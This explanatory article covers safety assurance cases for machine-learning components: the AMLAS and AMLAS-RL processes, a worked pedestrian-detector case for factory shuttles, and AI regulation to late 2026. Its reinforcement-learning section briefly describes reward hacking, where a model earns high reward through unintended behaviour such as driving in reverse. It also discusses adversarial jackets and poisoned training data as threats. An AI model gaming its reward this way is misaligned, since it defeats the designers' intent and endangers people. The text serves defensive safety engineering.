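Under the ExamAI proposal, developers should argue for their chosen measures in each case. They first show that conventional software could hardly do the job, and then that the rest of the system limits the consequences of the model's errors as far as reasonably practicable. For each model that remains, they argue that they have made critical failures as unlikely as reasonably practicable and that the remaining failure rate meets a numerical target. This approach partly resembles fixed rules, because every developer follows the same outline of the argument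 and only the measures vary.

### How to build an assurance case

Suppose a factory uses driverless shuttles to carry parts around its site at up to 15 kilometres per hour. A learned detector finds pedestrians in the camera images. The assurance case would have these elements:

- Claim: a statement that can be true or false, such as "The shuttles will injure no more than one person in ten years."
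- Context: the conditions under which the claim holds, including the site map, the speed limit and the weather.
- Strategy: the reasoning that divides the claim into smaller ones, for instance about the detector, the brakes and the people on the site.
- Evidence: the test reports, analyses and records that support the smallest claims.
- Counter-argument: a reason to doubt a claim, which the developer must answer or accept as a limit on the case.

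Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree, with the main claim at the top. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of templates for such trees at the consultancy Adelard, for the British defence laboratory Dstl. In their method, engineers who split a claim into smaller ones must add a "side claim" to explain why the smaller claims are enough. The method calls counter-arguments "defeaters".

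One of their examples shows how a defeater works. If five sensors each detect 90% of objects and fail independently, a majority vote detects 99.1%. The side claim is that the failures are independent. A possible defeater is that all five sensors were trained on data that lacked the same kind of object, so all five may miss it. The developer must then find evidence of independence or claim less than 99.1%.

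### The six stages of AMLAS

For a learned component, the York group's AMLAS process sets out which claims to make and when to collect the evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, go through it with the same stop-sign detector that Hawkins used for ISO/PAS 8800:

1. Scoping. Engineers describe the component, the system and its surroundings, and decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the component. These requirements do not yet mention machine learning.
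2. Requirements. They translate these into requirements on the model, covering at least performance and robustness. They check the translation by expert review, or by simulating a system whose component meets the requirements.
3. Data. They specify what makes the data relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example's images come from Germany, so developers must remove signs that British roads don't have.
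4. Learning. They record each design decision and the reason for it. If several trained models pass the internal tests, they choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and phantom ones.
5. Verification. People outside the development team test the model on data that the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment. Engineers test the model again on the vehicle's own hardware, which may store its weights less precisely. They also list the assumptions behind the case and monitor whether these stay true.

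A failure at any stage can send developers back to an earlier one. Paterson and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in Hawkins's limit on phantom signs.

The last stage can expose hazards that nobody foresaw. When hospitals began to use an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, its developers found that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A fixed test of diagnostic accuracy would have counted such a result as a success, but Paterson and colleagues report that the finding led the team to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis.

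### When a component learns by trial and error

AMLAS assumes that a model learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results, so there is no fixed data set to inspect. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) therefore adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning, calling the result AMLAS-RL.

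In the third stage, developers write plans for training and internal testing instead of collecting data sets, and an independent team writes a plan for verification. The developers also record the reward function, because a model can earn a high reward by behaving in a way they didn't intend. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its load. After deployment, engineers log sequences of actions, because a single action may look harmless.

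Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle in no more than 10%, and never spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

| Test | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time in unsafe zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 7.6% | 15.9 steps |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 5.4% | 15.5 steps |
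| Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 7.6% | 23.5 steps |

The targeted trials exposed a weakness that the random ones had missed, which is a good reason to have an independent team write its own plan. But the random trials were weaker evidence than Imrie and colleagues suggest. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate below 58%, and an average of 15.9 steps doesn't rule out missions that took more than 20.

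The verifiers' formal properties contain another mistake. The paper assigns one code to a collision and another to reaching the goal, then swaps them in the formulas. As written, the formulas require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense only with the right codes, so this is probably a printing error. Readers can find the mistake because the paper states both the requirement and the formula meant to express it.

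### One case for a pedestrian detector

AMLAS covers only the component, so the factory's case has to connect the detector to the rest of the site. Suppose the shuttles meet people 100,000 times a year. A conventional lidar function brakes for anything in the shuttle's path, whatever the detector reports. The case could then make four claims:

| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence | Counter-argument to answer |
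|---|---|---|---|
| Performance target | The detector misses no more than one person in 1,000 | 3,000 separate encounters without a miss | The encounters were all in daylight |
| Protection | Lidar braking fails in no more than one in 500 of those misses | 1,500 staged approaches without a failure, using dummies that the detector misses | Wet, dark clothing may defeat both sensors |
| Human reaction | At least half the people still in danger step aside | Observation of staff who have worked near the shuttles for months | People carrying loads may not see the shuttle |
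| Resistance to attack | Site staff notice any attack on the detector and stop the shuttles within a day | Trials by an independent team | The team may have had too little time |

The strategy is to multiply the first three factors:

100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/500 × 1/2 = 0.1 injuries a year

This is the one injury in ten years that the main claim allows. The calculation needs a side claim that the evidence for each factor comes from the cases left over after the earlier factors. In particular, the dummies in the lidar tests must resemble the people the detector misses. The site's human operator gets credit only for stopping the shuttles once a problem is visible, not for preventing a sudden collision.

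Published cases are less ambitious. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains an AMLAS case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that assists a driver on country roads. The case includes all 34 documents and other items required by AMLAS.

An earlier paper, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), explains the role of human control in the argument. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, and a "safety cage" is meant to reduce the danger further. If SMIRK brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, another vehicle may hit the car from behind. The driver offers little protection against false braking, so an assurance case needs a separate limit on it.

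SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. The case therefore shows that a team can complete the process and publish all of it for others to inspect, but it gives no evidence about safety on real roads. The 2021 paper also described a planned version that would retrain its networks every night. AMLAS's deployment stage applies to every update, so each car would need new evidence after each retraining.

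### Where resistance to attack belongs

Engineers can put resistance to attack in three places in the assurance case. One is a claim about a component, for example that the detector still finds a person when any small patch of the image changes. This claim would sit beside the detector's other robustness claims. The robustness claims in AMLAS mainly concern natural variation such as rain, so developers have to add this one and explain why it matters for the vehicle. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues conclude in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) that correct outputs on slightly changed versions of particular images are not evidence that the whole system is robust.

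When resistance is treated as a security claim, the safety argument relies on it but another team defends it. The shuttle's safety case might assume that nobody can replace the images between the camera and the detector, or tamper with the training data. The 2020 report recommends PAS 11281, a British specification on how security affects safety in connected vehicles, for examining such assumptions systematically. The safety case holds only while the security claim does, so the security team has to tell the safety team about every relevant new attack.

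The third place is among the counter-arguments, where most of the attacks in the Adelard templates appear. Bloomfield and colleagues list poisoned training data, for example, and inputs designed to make a monitor switch the vehicle into a restricted mode. Such inputs might injure nobody but could stop every shuttle on the site. The monitor template leaves the threat model and human takeover out of scope, so its users have to supply both.

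The factory example shows how much a single attack can change. Suppose somebody distributes work jackets with a pattern that hides the wearer from the detector, and a tenth of all encounters involve one. The detector then misses 10,000 people a year, and the expected number of injuries rises to

10,000 × 1/500 × 1/2 = 10 a year

This is a hundred times what the main claim allows. If staff stop the shuttles within a day, the attack adds only about 0.03 expected injuries. Staff have a good chance of noticing the attack, because the shuttles can log every time the lidar triggers braking for someone the detector did not report. This happens about twice a week without an attack and about 27 times a day with the jackets. The reasoning fails if the jackets also absorb laser light.

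Starting with the counter-argument seems best, because it is an objection to the claim about injuries. The answer may then be a more resistant detector, a security measure or, as here, a log and a stop button. A team that starts with the component claim could spend its whole budget on hardening the detector and never consider the log.

Developers of general-purpose AI models use similar arguments to show that their safeguards resist misuse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main forms. A developer may claim that the model lacks a harmful capability, that the remaining risk is below a set threshold, or that the model adds no more risk than existing tools. The evidence comes largely from evaluations and from people who try to get around the safeguards. Several layers of defence can support the claim, because an attacker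 must get past all of them. These cases are harder to keep valid than the shuttle's, because developers discover some capabilities only after training and the supplier may update the model without the user's consent.

### Can an assessor trust the argument?

The most serious criticism of assurance cases is that people who set out to prove a system safe will find reasons to believe it. The engineer Nancy Leveson made this criticism in 2011 and argued that analysts should instead look for ways in which the system is unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Consultants and engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, but it missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved had assumed from the start that the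 aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

Defeaters directly address this criticism. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the main claim, and they held workshops where outside experts looked for weaknesses. This should help if the people looking for defeaters don't depend on the project's success. A checklist is less open to such bias in one respect, because the developer must answer questions that someone else chose.

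It is also hard to decide how sure an assessor should be of the conclusion. If a case rests on ten independent claims and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. In practice the claims are seldom independent, and nobody knows how to combine the doubts reliably. A review that Adler and Klaes cite found "no plausible justification" for using the proposed methods to decide which critical systems to deploy. Bloomfield and colleagues treat calculating confidence as a research topic. In many situations they recommend a qualitative approach, in which developers deal with each defeater until it is no longer a significant source of doubt.

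An argued assurance case leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. Experts at the ExamAI workshop worried that different auditors would reach different conclusions about the same case. They also pointed out that few people know both safety engineering and data science, that suppliers may not want to reveal how their components work, and that a checklist can be faster and cheaper.

There is also little evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents. Paterson and colleagues cite uses of AMLAS for sepsis treatment, pedestrian braking and wildfire alerts, but say they are still evaluating its effectiveness. These examples show that teams can apply AMLAS, but none compares the safety of the resulting systems with that of systems built under fixed rules. Supporters of assurance cases can fairly answer that fixed rules also lack evidence of effectiveness, since the standards define no measure of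 how well their software techniques work.

Adler and Klaes suggest that the law fix the first steps of the argument and make the resulting claims compulsory. For the factory, a rule could set the tolerable injury rate and require separate evidence for the detector and the lidar, as well as an independent search for defeaters, while leaving the rest of the argument to the developer. This compromise seems better than either pure approach because conventional parts such as the lidar controller can continue to follow fixed rules, and competitors would at least have to prove the same claims about their learned components.

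### The rules in December 2026

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, comes closest to a rulebook for assurance cases. It was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It includes safety performance indicators, measurements attached to individual claims in the case. For example, the factory could track the share of missed pedestrians for whom the lidar also fails to trigger braking. If that share rose above one in 500, the attached claim would be false and the operator would have to act, even if nobody had been hurt.

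The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, replaces the directive that Adler and Klaes criticise. The draft regulation they examined would require manufacturers to assess risks that emerge after sale from a machine's evolving or autonomous behaviour. Performance indicators would be one way to monitor those risks.

The EU has also postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 15. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For the uses listed in Annex III, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital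 Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case, so the general date may not apply to robots. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the European Commission still has to issue guidelines on parts of the Act's risk and quality management provisions.

A draft European standard, prEN 18228, is meant to supply the detail on risk management. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the enquiry on the draft began in May 2026 and publication is planned for March 2027. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Two manufacturers of the same shuttle could therefore both follow the standard and accept different injury rates. Under the draft, foreseeable misuse also includes intentional acts, so a provider cannot ignore the jackets just because someone meant to cause harm.

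ISO (2026) published newer guidance for medical devices in June. ISO/TS 24971-2 explains how to apply ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, to those that use machine learning. It excludes large language models and generative AI.

The United Nations rules on automated driving come closest to the compromise between law and argument. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum approved the same requirements under two international agreements. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, the central criterion is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describes the rules as relying more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests.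 The law thus sets the main claim, and the manufacturer has to argue that its system satisfies it.

Neither version immediately changes what manufacturers must do. Under the 1958 agreement, the requirements form draft UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force. The official notice (United Nations, 2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, each country has to put the rules into its own law (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

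Differences between assessors matter most under the 1958 agreement. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries that apply the agreement will accept one another's automated vehicles without further checks. A manufacturer whose safety case persuades the most lenient authority could then sell its cars in all of these countries. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that a guidance document submitted to the forum's November session covers the structure of the safety case and the evidence for each requirement, so that authorities in different countries apply the rules in the same way.
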